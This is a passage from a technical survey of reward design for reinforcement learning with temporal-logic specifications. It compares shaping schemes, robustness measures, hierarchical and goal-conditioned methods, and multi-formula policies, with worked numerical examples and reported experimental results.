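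| What happens | Potentials 0.9, 1, 0, 0 | Potentials −2, −1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| still waiting for q | −0.09 | 0.2 |
| reaches q | 0 | 1.1 |
| still waiting for p | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| reaches p and is done | 0 | 2 |
| enters O before q | −0.9 | 2 |
| enters O after q | −1 | 1 |

In the corridor, the best policy had a value of 0.590. Its value is now −0.310 with the first set of potentials and 2.590 with the second, while standing still forever has values of −0.9 and 2. Both sets preserve the ranking, but they affect early learning very differently. With the second set, a robot that enters O on its first step immediately receives 2, as much as for completing the task. An untrained agent will therefore start by heading for the obstacle, and must unlearn this once it discovers what the other actions lead to. Giving "failed" a lower potential would discourage this, but the total reward added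 by the potentials would then depend on how the run ended, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Time limits cause a similar problem. Suppose training runs stop after 40 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, which makes the first set of potentials 0.99, 1, 0 and 0. The only route takes 25 steps and succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise it leads into O. Taking the route is worth 0.8 × 0.99²⁴ − 0.99, or −0.36. A robot that stands still until time runs out keeps the leftover term γᵀΦ(u_T), for a total of 0.66 − 0.99, or −0.33. Standing still is therefore the best policy for the shaped reward. Setting the potential to 0 when time runs out solves this, but the robot then has to observe the clock.

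Potentials over automaton states also give no guidance within a stage. The robot receives the same −0.09 on every step until it happens to find q.

### Potentials for tasks that never end

Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, extend this kind of shaping to LDBAs, and so to all of LTL. They start from eventual discounting, with a reward of 1 at each accepting state. They then estimate a value V(b) for each automaton state b, using a table of probabilities for the transitions between automaton states, and add

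γ(b′)V(b′) − V(b)

to the reward, where γ(b′) is the discount factor at the state the automaton enters.

Until the agent first reaches an accepting state, a table built only from its own transition counts implies that every automaton state is worth 0, and the extra reward disappears. Bagatella and colleagues therefore start from an optimistic prior that treats all transitions the automaton allows from a state as equally likely, and update it with the observed counts. In their grid experiments, the prior had the weight of 1,000 observed transitions from each state.

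In the running example, a robot waiting for p can stay in that state, finish or fail, so half of the departures from that state lead to success under the prior. As fractions of the highest possible value, the potentials are 0.25 for "waiting for q", 0.5 for "waiting for p", 1 for "done" and 0 for "failed". From the first episode on, the robot gains 0.25 for reaching q safely and loses 0.25 or 0.5 for entering O, depending on the stage. Steps within a stage carry no penalty.

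The proof that shaping preserves the best policy now needs an extra condition. Because discounting happens only at accepting states, the leftover term vanishes only in runs that keep visiting them. Suppose the robot has reached q, and the only route to p succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise leads into O. Taking the route is worth 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.1. Standing still forever is worth 0, because the robot keeps its potential of 0.5. The best policy for the shaped reward is therefore to stand still, which satisfies the specification with probability 0 instead of 0.4. If the robot tries the route often enough, the counts lower the potential to 0.4 and the two options tie. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail in random environments with a permanent failed state, but point out that it holds for the best policies in the tasks they tested.

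Experiments compared the new method with plain learning, with a potential based on how often the agent had visited each automaton state, and with counterfactual replay, which reuses each step as if it had happened in other automaton states. In deterministic grid worlds, the new method had the largest advantage on the harder versions of the tasks. In one task, the robot had to walk down a corridor without stepping out of it. From the start, the new method penalised leaving the corridor, whereas the count-based potential did so only after many failures. Results were noisier for a simulated robot arm, a four-legged robot and a two-legged "cheetah", where the new method roughly matched the better baselines on easier tasks and seemed to do better on harder ones. The method cannot help when random exploration never triggers an automaton transition.

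### Bonuses that reward stopping short

Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, reward progress directly, without a potential. They measure how far each automaton state u is from acceptance:

d(u) = the minimum over next states u′ of [d(u′) + log₂(2ⁿ / m)]

where n is the number of propositions and m is the number of labels that take the automaton from u to u′, so a transition that few labels trigger counts as a long one. Accepting states have a distance of 0, and states from which success is impossible have a large fixed distance. The "progression" reward pays d(u) − d(u′) for each advance, but only if the automaton can never return from u′ to u. In the parcel example, this rule stops the robot from collecting the bonus repeatedly, but only by removing the bonus for picking up the parcel altogether.

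Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once may change the task. In an example by Kwon and colleagues, a robot has 25 steps to collect an orange and a blue flag, in either order, while avoiding a yellow one. The distances are 2 at the start, 1 after one flag and 0 after both. A "hybrid" version of the reward also charges a tenth of the current distance for each step without progress, and multiplies the bonuses by 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, three policies have these values:

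| Policy | Completion only | Progression | Hybrid | Adaptive progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collects blue after 10 steps, then runs out of time | 0 | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 |
| collects orange after 16 steps and blue after 20 | 0.14 | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 |
| walks into the yellow flag after 5 steps | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |

Only the second policy completes the task. The progression reward ranks it below the first, because an early bonus for the blue flag is worth more than two later ones. Under the hybrid reward, walking into the yellow flag scores highest because it ends the penalties soonest. In both cases, the highest-ranked policy's satisfaction probability falls from 1 to 0.

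The adaptive version updates the distances during training. After every N episodes, it checks how often the agent completes the task. If the rate is below a chosen threshold, it adds a constant θ to the distance of every state at least as far from acceptance as the closest point the current policy reaches. With θ = 100, the distance after one flag rises from 1 to 101, so collecting the second flag earns 101 instead of 1. Repeated updates make the final reward much larger than the earlier one, so the ranking of policies approaches that of a reward for completion alone. The agent still earns a reward for the first flag, which gives it something to learn from.

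Kwon and colleagues prove that, after some number of updates, a policy that is optimal for the reward also achieves the best possible task progression. But their measure of progression depends only on how far through the automaton a policy can get, not how often it gets there. A policy that finishes in 1 per cent of runs has the same progression as one that finishes in 99 per cent, so the theorem does not guarantee a high satisfaction probability in random environments.

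Kwon and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds, a world of moving balls and a simulated cheetah, comparing it with reward-machine algorithms that use potential-based shaping. It generally learned sooner and completed the tasks more often, but two of the three baselines did better in an office world with random movement errors. Kwon and colleagues suggest that their agent went to the nearest coffee machine, which made the rest of its route longer.

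The advantage was clearest on tasks that could not be completed, for example because the office was blocked. The adaptive agent achieved the subgoals that were still possible, while the baselines learned little. Potential-based shaping was unlikely to do better, because when no policy can satisfy the specification, all policies score equally, and shaping keeps them equal. Completing as much of the task as possible is a different objective from satisfying the formula.

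An agent can also settle for part of a task even when the reward ranks the policies correctly. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) had a cart balance a pole while moving to a region A on the left and then to a region B on the right. Their hand-written reward machine gave 1 per step at first, 2 per step once the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Completing the task earned about 3,000 per episode, but some policies kept the cart around A and earned about 800, because moving towards B risked dropping the pole and the agent had not yet discovered the larger reward there. They added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 consecutive steps, counted from any step between 100 and 200. The agent then learned to reach B in all ten training runs. Designing the second machine required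 knowing that the agent was getting stuck around A.

### Scoring how well a run satisfies the formula

A reward needs a measure of distance as well as the automaton to give guidance within a stage. Li, Vasile and Belta proposed truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) for this purpose in 2016. Signal temporal logic (STL), which engineers already used to monitor physical systems, works in much the same way. Its basic conditions are inequalities such as "speed is below 10", and its operators can include time limits such as "within 30 steps". Both logics assign each run a number called its robustness, which works like the degree of satisfaction in SPECTRL.

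The robustness of f(s) > b is f(s) − b. "And" and "always" again take the smallest value, and "or" and "eventually" the largest. For "φ until ψ", the robustness is

max over t of min(value of ψ at t, lowest value of φ before t)

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, by Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), includes a task in which a robot's position x must rise above 3 and later fall below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. The highest possible robustness is 1.5, because at x = 4.5 the robot is 1.5 above the target of 3 and 1.5 below the limit of 6.

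Suppose a run of 500 steps peaks at 4.5 but only just gets to −3.2 on the left. Its robustness is 0.2, set by the single step at −3.2. Improving any of the other 499 steps doesn't change the score, and the score doesn't show which step was the bottleneck. A policy that handles the first target badly but safely gets the same 0.2 as one that handles it perfectly.

The minimum also compares quantities in different units. If a robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle and 3 metres per second below its speed limit, the robustness of staying clear of the obstacle and under the limit is 0.5, and only the distance matters. With the distance in centimetres, the robustness is the smaller of 50 and 3, and only the speed matters. The choice of units therefore weights the two requirements, even though the formula has no explicit weights. The functions f must also be designed by hand, and a straight-line distance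 may again ignore an obstacle.

Like SPECTRL's shaped reward, average robustness can also favour the wrong policy in a random environment. Suppose one policy has a robustness of 1.5 in 40 per cent of runs and −0.5 in the rest, while another always has 0.2. The first has the higher average, 0.3, but violates the specification in 60 per cent of runs, whereas the second always satisfies it. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid optimising expected robustness because of this risk.

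### Feedback at every step

TLTL scores a run only once it is over, whereas the quantitative monitors of Adalat and Belardinelli reward the current degree of satisfaction after every step. The monitors use values between 0 and 1, so quantities in different units can be compared, but someone has to write a function for each proposition. For a cart that should move to position 2 while balancing a pole, "at the goal" has a value of the position divided by 2, and "balanced" falls from 1 to 0 as the pole's angle grows to 0.209 radians. Once the robot violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less at every step for the rest of the run.

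They compared these monitors with monitors that use only true and false, and with each environment's standard hand-written reward, in 12 environments. The table shows the average task completion over the whole of training for five of them:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True/false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
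| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the true/false one in 11 of the 12 environments, but clearly beat the hand-written reward in only two. The exception, Frozen Lake, contradicts Adalat and Belardinelli's statement that quantitative monitors always do at least as well as true/false ones. A likely reason, which they mention, is that in small grid worlds a distance that ignores obstacles can draw the agent to the wrong places. The measure of completion may favour their method, because for the cart it is the average of the same two functions that the quantitative monitor uses in its reward.

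Bozkurt and colleagues' reward machines for STL are built for formulas with time limits, such as "whenever the robot leaves the target region, it must return within one time unit". The compiler turns the formula into an automaton with a clock, and the machine keeps a list of entries, each with a clock value and a probability for every automaton state. When the robot leaves the region, the machine adds a new entry with its own clock.

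The probabilities come from treating each measurement as slightly uncertain. In one example, the target region runs from 3 to 5 and the robot is at 3.1, just 0.1 inside it. The machine therefore treats the robot as inside with probability 0.6. The other 0.4 is split equally between a new entry, which checks that the robot returns in time, and the original one, which detects later departures. The accepting state then holds a probability of 0.8, and the robot receives 0.8 times the full reward. The reward rises gradually as the robot moves further into the region.

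Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1. But a run has a return of 1 only if it receives the full reward at every step. If the robot first has to travel to a target, it receives nothing on the way and its return stays below 1, so the theorem does not apply. For policies with lower returns, they use the return as a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, but this bound may be well below the true value. The list also has a limited length, 50 entries in the experiments, and the machine treats anything beyond that as failure.

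The experiments used the task with targets at 3 and −3 in five simulated environments, from a cart-pole to a robotic hand. A harder version also required the robot to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The baseline agents received robustness as their reward. Some saw the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and others had a recurrent neural network. On the simpler version, agents with the reward machine quickly learned to satisfy the specification in every run and outperformed the baselines in all environments but one. On the harder version, the baselines did much worse, while the agents with the reward machine still came close to fully satisfying the specification.

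The baselines lacked both the machine's memory and its rewards, so this comparison does not show which mattered more. However, when Bozkurt and colleagues replaced the gradual probabilities with true-or-false values, the satisfaction rate usually changed little. The probabilities mainly gave wider safety margins, so most of the benefit came from the automaton and its memory.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use STL only to trigger the transitions of hand-written machines. They compared such a machine with the environment's own reward in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, with five training runs per grid size. On the 12 × 12 grid, agents with the machine opened the door after 27 steps on average, while baseline agents took 926, including runs that timed out. The baseline's average reward was 0.197 with a standard deviation of 0.44, which is what one successful run and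 four failures would produce. But the baseline did about as badly on the smallest grid, 6 × 6, and succeeded every time on the 7 × 7 grid, so luck played a large part. The machine also added a reward for the key and a memory of having it, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

### Learning from derivatives

A differentiable simulator calculates the next state and how a small change in the action would change it. A learner can chain these derivatives to work out how to adjust every action in a run to increase the return, instead of trying random changes. This does not work with ordinary compiled rewards, because moving slightly closer to q changes neither the label nor the reward, so the reward's derivative is zero almost everywhere.

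Bozkurt and colleagues make the labels gradual. If a proposition is true when g(s) > 0, its soft label is the probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g(s)))

which is 0.5 at the boundary and approaches 0 or 1 further away. The automaton state becomes a list of probabilities, one for each state, and the reward is proportional to the probability of being in an accepting state. Every step of this calculation has a derivative.

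The paper illustrates the method with a car travelling at 10 metres per second that must stop in a parking area between 10 and 20 metres ahead, without entering the grass beyond. Constant braking between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared succeeds, and anything else fails. With ordinary labels, the return jumps at those two values and is nearly flat elsewhere. Soft labels turn the jumps into slopes. The slopes are still slight over most of the range, but the simulator computes derivatives precisely enough to follow them.

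The soft label also depends on the units of g. A car one metre inside the boundary has a label of 0.73 if g is in metres, but if g is in centimetres the label is practically 1 and the slope is almost zero.

Soft labels can also give credit for a task the robot never performs. Suppose a robot must visit q repeatedly but stays 7 metres outside it forever. The satisfaction probability is 0, but the soft label for q is 0.0009 at every step. With the earlier method's discount factors, 0.99 at accepting states and 0.99999 elsewhere, this credit adds up to a return of 0.48 over an infinite run, because later steps are barely discounted while the robot waits. Bozkurt and colleagues' bound on the gap between soft and ordinary returns is only 0.08 in this case, so it fails for the discount factors that make the ordinary reward accurate. Over 1,000 steps the false credit is only about 0.009, so it may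 not have affected their experiments. They note that soft labels must be exactly 0 or 1 beyond some threshold and rely on the computer's rounding to ensure this, but in single-precision arithmetic the label doesn't round to 0 until the robot is nearly 90 metres from q.

On the cart-pole task where SAC learned nothing, two algorithms that use derivatives reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. They also learned faster and reached higher returns than SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard algorithm, on three simulated legged robots. These robots had to accelerate and then stop without letting their bodies drop too low. The published scores are soft returns, which only approximate the satisfaction probability.

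When the same two algorithms received ordinary rewards, they mostly did worse than PPO and SAC, and they learned no reasonable policy for the two most complex robots. As with the STL reward machines, making the reward gradual did little for ordinary learners. PPO and SAC, which do not use derivatives, performed the same with soft and ordinary rewards. The gain came from the derivatives, which a physical robot cannot provide, so this method needs an accurate differentiable model of the robot.

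### Speed of learning and fidelity to the specification

A reward that guides the robot at every step needs information missing from the formula, such as a distance, a scale or a guess about which transitions are difficult. When this information goes directly into the reward, any error in it becomes part of the task. The robot then stops at the nearer flag or waits at the near side of a wall. Potentials over automaton states avoid this because they use only information already in the formula, but for the same reason they cannot help the robot find q.

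A potential can depend on the environment state as well as the automaton state, as Camacho and colleagues proposed in 2017. In the corridor, if Φ(s, u) is the true value of each pair, a robot waiting for p in cell 2 receives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for moving right and 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 for moving left, so it can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. No one knows the true values before training, but a rough distance to the next goal can replace them. If the distance ignores a wall, the robot loses time exploring the near side of the wall, but the best policy is unchanged as long as the potential is 0 wherever a run ends.

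The recent dense schemes put their distances directly into the reward instead. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues leave STL shaping, modelled on potential-based shaping, to future work. For now, they tune the rewards and penalties by hand in a simulated motorway task and check the car's behaviour separately. Every 100,000 training steps, they run 100 test episodes and measure how often the car satisfies formulas such as "eventually stay in the right-hand lane for 15 steps". Because these formulas are not part of the reward, a change that speeds up learning but worsens the intended behaviour shows up as a lower satisfaction rate.

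## How does the cost grow with the specification, and what reduces it?

A specification can make compiling or learning harder in three ways. Its automaton can be large, so compiling it takes more time and memory. The product of the automaton and the environment can be large, which gives the learner more situations to learn about. The task can also be long, with many stages between the start and the first reward. These three difficulties do not always grow together, and most methods reduce only one or two of them.

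### How large an automaton can get

An LTLf formula is translated first into a nondeterministic automaton and then into a deterministic one, and each step can increase the size exponentially. A state of the nondeterministic automaton is a set of subformulas that the rest of the run must satisfy, so a formula with n subformulas can need about 2ⁿ states, in line with the exponential bound of De Giacomo and Vardi. A state of the deterministic automaton is a set of those states, so it can have 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, or about 4.3 billion when n = 5.

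Most formulas stay far below the worst case, but even a simple one can cause exponential growth in the second step. Suppose the robot must be at q exactly 19 steps before the end of the run. A nondeterministic automaton needs only 21 states, because it can guess which visit to q is the right one and count the steps from there. A deterministic automaton has to track which of the last 20 labels contained q, which takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million.

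An LDBA for a standard LTL formula can also be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* cites this bound from a 2016 paper by Sickert and colleagues, but describes it as growth in the number of propositions. The example with q has only one proposition, so its growth must come from the formula's length. More propositions cause a separate problem, because n propositions have 2ⁿ possible labels. Translation software avoids most of this overhead by storing conditions such as "q and not O" instead of a column for every label.

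### Ten places on a grid

Suppose a robot has to visit ten places. If the order is fixed, the automaton only has to count the places visited so far, which takes 11 states. If the robot may visit them in any order, the automaton has to record which places it has visited, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each subset of the ten places. The formula for any order is no longer than the one for a fixed order, because it only joins ten "eventually" formulas with "and".

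| | Fixed order | Any order |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton states | 11 | 1,024 |
| Product states | 110,000 | 10.24 million |
| Q-table entries, with four moves per cell | 440,000 | 40.96 million |
| Product states added by an eleventh place | 10,000 | 10.24 million |
| Average number of visits before a random robot finishes | 100 | 29 |

A large automaton does not always mean a hard task. The any-order product is 93 times as large, but a robot choosing places at random completes the task in less than a third of the time, because every new place counts as progress. The last row assumes that the robot is equally likely to visit any of the ten places each time.

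For a robot with continuous positions, a neural network replaces the table. The network takes the automaton state as an input, so a larger automaton gives it more behaviours to learn. The choice of language or reward can enlarge the problem further. For example, a plain SPECTRL list of the possible orders would have 3,628,800 (10!) entries. The limit-average machine of Le and colleagues adds an exponential factor because it records every transition seen so far.

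### Using each step for every automaton state

Counterfactual experience reduces the number of steps the robot has to take in a large product. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the fact that the environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the state of the reward machine. After the robot moves from s to s′ with action a, the learner does the following for every machine state u:

1. Look up the next machine state u′ and the reward r that the label of this move would have produced from u.
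2. Update the table as if the robot had moved from (s, u) to (s′, u′) and received r.

In the corridor, suppose the robot wanders to p in cell 4 before it has been to q. It earns nothing, and ordinary Q-learning learns nothing. With counterfactual updates, the learner also records that the same move would have completed the task if the robot had been waiting for p:

Q((3, waiting for p), right) ← 1

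A robot that moves at random needs 34 steps on average to earn its first reward, but only 14 to make its first move into cell 4, which gives the learner its first useful entry. In the task with ten places in a fixed order, the learner finds out how to finish when the robot first visits the tenth place, which takes 10 random visits on average instead of 100. The learner still has to pass the value of finishing back through the nine earlier stages.

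Each invented transition has the right probability for its pair (s, u), so tabular Q-learning still converges. But the method needs a learner that, like Q-learning, can use experience from actions its current policy would not have chosen, which rules out PPO in its usual form. The method also needs more computation, though less experience. In the any-order task, each move leads to 1,023 updates, one for every automaton state except the final one, and the table still has 40.96 million entries.

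Voloshin and colleagues extended the idea to LDBAs in 2023 and combined it with eventual discounting. The learner can also generate experience of the automaton's jumps without moving the robot.

### One policy for each edge of a task graph

DIRL, the 2021 algorithm of Jothimurugan and colleagues, divides the task into subtasks and learns them separately. It first turns a SPECTRL specification into a graph. Each vertex represents a region the robot may have to reach, and each edge represents the subtask of getting from one region to the next while obeying the safety conditions. The graph has at most one more vertex than the specification has operators, so its size cannot grow exponentially with the specification, as it can when translating from LTLf.

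DIRL trains a separate neural network for each edge and runs it to estimate P, its probability of success. Each edge has weight −log P. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success probabilities. DIRL finds this path with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

In the main example, a robot starts in the bottom-left room of a 3 × 3 building. It must go to the top-left or the bottom-right room, then to the top-right room, and avoid an obstacle throughout. The obstacle lies on the way to the top-left room, which makes the bottom-right room look like the easier choice. But walls block the direct way from there to the top-right room. Suppose the trained policies have these success probabilities:

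| Subtask | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| start to top left | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| start to bottom right | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| top left to top right | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| bottom right to top right | 0.10 | 2.303 |

A robot that always picks the easier next subtask goes to the bottom-right room and completes the task with probability 0.099. DIRL proceeds as follows:

1. It trains the two policies that leave the start.
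2. The bottom-right room has the lowest cost so far, so DIRL trains the policy from there to the top-right room. The total cost of this path is 2.313.
3. The top-left room is next, and the path through it to the top-right room has a total cost of 0.211.
4. The top-right room is now the cheapest region left. It is also the end of the task, so DIRL returns the path through the top-left room, with a success probability of 0.81.

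DIRL never trains policies for edges out of a region if reaching that region has a higher cost than the best complete path. Because it works outwards from the start, it can also train each policy from realistic starting positions. For example, the policy from the top-left room to the top-right room is trained from the positions where the previous policy arrives.

DIRL can also still choose the worse path because of these starting positions. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that the weight of an edge does not depend on how the robot got there. Suppose two paths lead to the same room, where the next subtask begins. The first reaches the room with probability 0.95 but ends at the far side, from where the next subtask succeeds half the time. The second reaches it with probability 0.9, and the next subtask then succeeds with probability 0.9. DIRL keeps the first path because it is more likely to reach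 the room, and ends up with an overall success probability of 0.475 instead of 0.81. For this reason, Jothimurugan and colleagues describe their search order as an effective heuristic. They prove only that the returned policy satisfies the specification with probability at least equal to the product of the probabilities along its path.

The largest experiments used a 16-room building. In each segment of the task, the robot had to reach the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms through one of the other two corners. The longest specification had four segments, giving eight consecutive subtasks and a graph with 16 edges. DIRL learned good policies for all five specifications, while SPECTRL, TLTL, two reward-machine algorithms and a hierarchical learner all failed on specifications with more than one segment. The number of steps DIRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number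 of edges.

DIRL also learned three tasks for a simulated robot arm with 25 state variables, and the other methods were ineffective on all three. In the hardest task, the arm had to approach a block, grip it, lift it, and then move it through one of two pairs of positions. If no policy can complete an edge, that edge shows which part of the specification is causing the problem. Later methods for refining specifications automatically build on the same kind of graph.

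Two features of the experiments favour DIRL. First, it can restart the simulator from any state it has already seen, so it can practise the eighth subtask without first completing the other seven. When such restarts are impossible, Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest using the learned policies to reach the start of the subtask. If each of the seven policies succeeded with probability 0.9, more than half of the attempts would fail before reaching the eighth subtask. Second, DIRL trains each policy with a distance-based reward at every step, although its theory assumes that training maximises the probability of success.

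Growth in proportion to the number of edges helps only if the graph is small. A SPECTRL specification for visiting ten places in any order would be enormous, and so would its graph. The graph also cannot contain cycles, so it cannot represent the patrol.

### Combining the automaton with goal-reaching

A robot that can already get to (3, 4) has learned something about getting to (5, 10), but DIRL's separate networks do not share this knowledge. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, train one network that takes the current goal as an input. Their algorithm, ACQL, extracts two things from each automaton state:

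- a safety condition, which rules out every label that would make success impossible
- a list of subgoals, which are the places that would advance the automaton.

In the running example, the state "waiting for q" has the subgoal q and the safety condition "not O". If the specification allowed the robot to enter O after visiting q, the state "waiting for p" would have no safety condition.

Because the goal is an input, ACQL can use hindsight experience replay, a 2017 technique for learning from failed attempts. Suppose the robot heads for (5, 10) but ends up at (3, 4). The learner stores a second copy of the run with (3, 4) as the goal, which earns a reward. The robot gets useful feedback within a stage, even on runs where the automaton never advances.

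A second network estimates how safe each action is. If c is the current safety margin, such as the distance to O, and Q_c′ is the estimate for the next state and action, the network's target is

γ_c min(c, Q_c′) + (1 − γ_c) c

where γ_c rises towards 1 during training. Once γ_c is close to 1, the estimate approximates the lowest margin expected over the rest of the run. The robot then takes the action with the highest expected reward among those with a safety estimate above 0. A more common approach adds up a cost for each violation and sets a limit on the total, but someone then has to choose the limit.

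In a random environment, this constraint can allow actions that risk violating the specification. Suppose an action leads to a lowest margin of 0.5 with probability 0.9 and of −0.5 with probability 0.1. Its expected margin is 0.4, so the rule allows it, although the robot violates the specification in one run out of ten. Manganaris and colleagues prove that the two estimates converge when there are finitely many states and actions, but the expected margin still does not give the probability of staying safe.

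They tested ACQL on a point that moves in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". Each method trained for 5 million steps, with five training runs per task. The comparison included an algorithm with counterfactual experience and shaped rewards, and the Logical Options Framework, which learns a separate policy for each subgoal and received 5 million steps for each one. These are the success rates for the ant:

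| Task | ACQL | Logical Options | Counterfactual reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| two places in order | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| two places in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| one place, always avoiding a region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| avoid a region until the first place, then visit a second | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| go back and forth forever, always avoiding a region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

For the endless task, success meant completing one safe round in 1,000 steps. ACQL's advantage was mainly on the tasks with a region to avoid. On the other two tasks, the Logical Options Framework did at least as well with the point robot and about as well with the quadcopter. ACQL was also less reliable than most of its averages suggest. With the point robot, its success rate on the fourth task averaged 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 54.8, which is what three perfect training runs and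 two complete failures would give.

Both additions were necessary. Without hindsight replay, average success over the four tasks that can end fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest margin with a sum of costs, success on the tasks with safety conditions fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent. The poor results for the counterfactual reward machine show that reusing steps helps little if the robot seldom reaches a goal.

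The most complex specification had three places to visit in order and two obstacles to avoid. A simulated robot arm completed it in all 16 test runs, and the same policy then controlled a real arm in a storage cabinet. In the comparison on the three robots, regions to avoid existed only in the specification and did not block the robot's path, so the tests provide little evidence about mazes. ACQL requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes specifications such as "eventually always q". It uses only the current subgoals, so it can make the same mistake as the robot that chose the bottom-right room.

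### One policy for many formulas

The methods so far train a policy for a single specification. If a warehouse robot has to collect different items, it has to be retrained. A multi-task policy takes the formula as an input, so the robot can follow a new formula without further training. The main difficulty is representing the formula, because the network has to handle automaton states it has never seen.

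LTL2Action, a system from 2021, gives the network the formula itself. After each step, it rewrites the formula to show what the robot still has to do, as the compiler did for the running example, and a graph neural network takes the result as input. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true". A patrol formula never becomes "true", so the system handles only co-safe formulas.

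*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) instead describes each automaton state by what the robot could do next to satisfy the formula. It searches the LDBA for every path that leads to a cycle with an accepting state, then turns each path into a sequence of pairs, each listing the labels to reach and the labels to avoid. The running example gives the sequence "reach q and avoid O, then reach p and avoid O". The policy trains on sequences of this kind, and a second network learns to estimate how well the policy can follow them. Given a new formula, the robot follows the sequence with the highest estimated value.

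Giving the robot the complete sequence of goals prevents shortsighted choices. If it has to visit a blue zone and then a green one, the nearest blue zone may be far from any green one, so a slightly more distant blue zone may be better. A robot given only the first goal cannot take the distance to the green zone into account.

But the number of sequences can grow much faster than the automaton. If a robot must visit ten places in any order, the automaton has 1,024 states, but there are 3,628,800 possible orders, even if the robot visits only one place at a time. In the worst case, an automaton with |Q| states has about 2.7 × |Q|! paths (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026, *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*).

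*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) avoids long sequences by giving the policy only the next pair of what to reach and what to avoid. With eight zones that do not overlap, there are still 8 × 2⁷ = 1,024 possible pairs, since the policy may have to reach any one zone while avoiding any set of the others. If the zones can overlap in every combination, there are about 10⁷⁹ pairs.

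The solution is to remove the colours from the robot's observations. Suppose the robot has a distance sensor with 360 beams for each of the eight colours, or 2,880 readings in total. Once the subgoal is fixed, the robot only needs the distances to the target and to the nearest forbidden zone in each direction, which take 720 readings. Reaching green while avoiding blue then looks the same to the robot as reaching blue while avoiding green, so practising one also teaches the other. The method requires the same kind of sensor for every proposition, so it works for coloured zones but not for a mixture of places, fuel levels and doors.

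Guo and colleagues also treat the labels to avoid as a hard constraint, and their robot switches to another subgoal if it fails to reach the current one in time. They report that handling one subgoal at a time generalises to new formulas substantially better than existing methods, including policies that see the whole sequence.

Abate and colleagues give an example where this approach must fail. A robot has one of two tasks: collect a parcel and then a hammer, or collect a parcel and then a wrench. Each of two rooms contains a parcel, but only one has the right tool, and one-way conveyor belts prevent the robot from leaving the room it enters. The first subgoal is "parcel" in both tasks, so if the tasks are equally likely, a policy that sees only this subgoal succeeds at most half the time. If the robot could always turn back, choosing the wrong room would usually only delay it. The better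 method therefore depends on whether early choices are reversible, as well as on how easily the network can learn from each representation.

### Automata that carry their formulas

SemLTL, a system by Abate and colleagues, computes an automaton state only when the robot reaches it, so it never needs the whole automaton. It uses a newer translation that labels each state with the formula still to be satisfied. States of an LDBA can also have a second formula, which tracks progress on the current round of a task that repeats forever. Ordinary translation software gives states arbitrary numbers, which contain no information a network can use.

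The network receives numerical features of these formulas. One of them, "trueness", estimates how easy a formula is to satisfy. It replaces each temporal subformula with an independent variable and calculates the fraction of true-or-false assignments that make the result true. For the running example, with A for the whole formula and B for (not O) U p, the values are:

| Label read at the start | What remains | Trueness | Change |
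|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | A | 0.5 | – |
| {p} | A | 0.5 | 0 |
| {q} | B or A | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| {O} | false | 0 | −0.5 |

The changes signal that the network should go to q, avoid O and ignore p for now. Trueness is only an approximation. For example, it gives a value of 0.25 to "eventually r, and never r", which no run can satisfy.

Another feature shows which propositions will matter after a given label. In the conveyor example, it shows that the hammer matters after the parcel. SemLTL learns the best policy with this feature but succeeds only half the time without it.

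However, the features do not capture the full order of a longer task. Under the published definitions, "a, then b, then c" and "a, then c, then b" have identical features at the start if the three places do not overlap. The features show that b and c both matter after a, but not which comes first. If the robot's first choice committed it to one of these orders, it would have to guess under SemLTL, just as it did with the parcel under the other methods.

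Abate and colleagues tested the system on a 7 × 7 grid of letters and in a continuous plane with eight coloured zones. They trained it on formulas with at most three stages on the grid and two in the plane. DeepLTL had ten minutes to choose its first action.

| Task | Environment | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven tasks from earlier work | zones | 9 | 52% | 93% | 92% |
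| one of 3 sequences of 3 places | zones | 83 | 66% | 98% | 93% |
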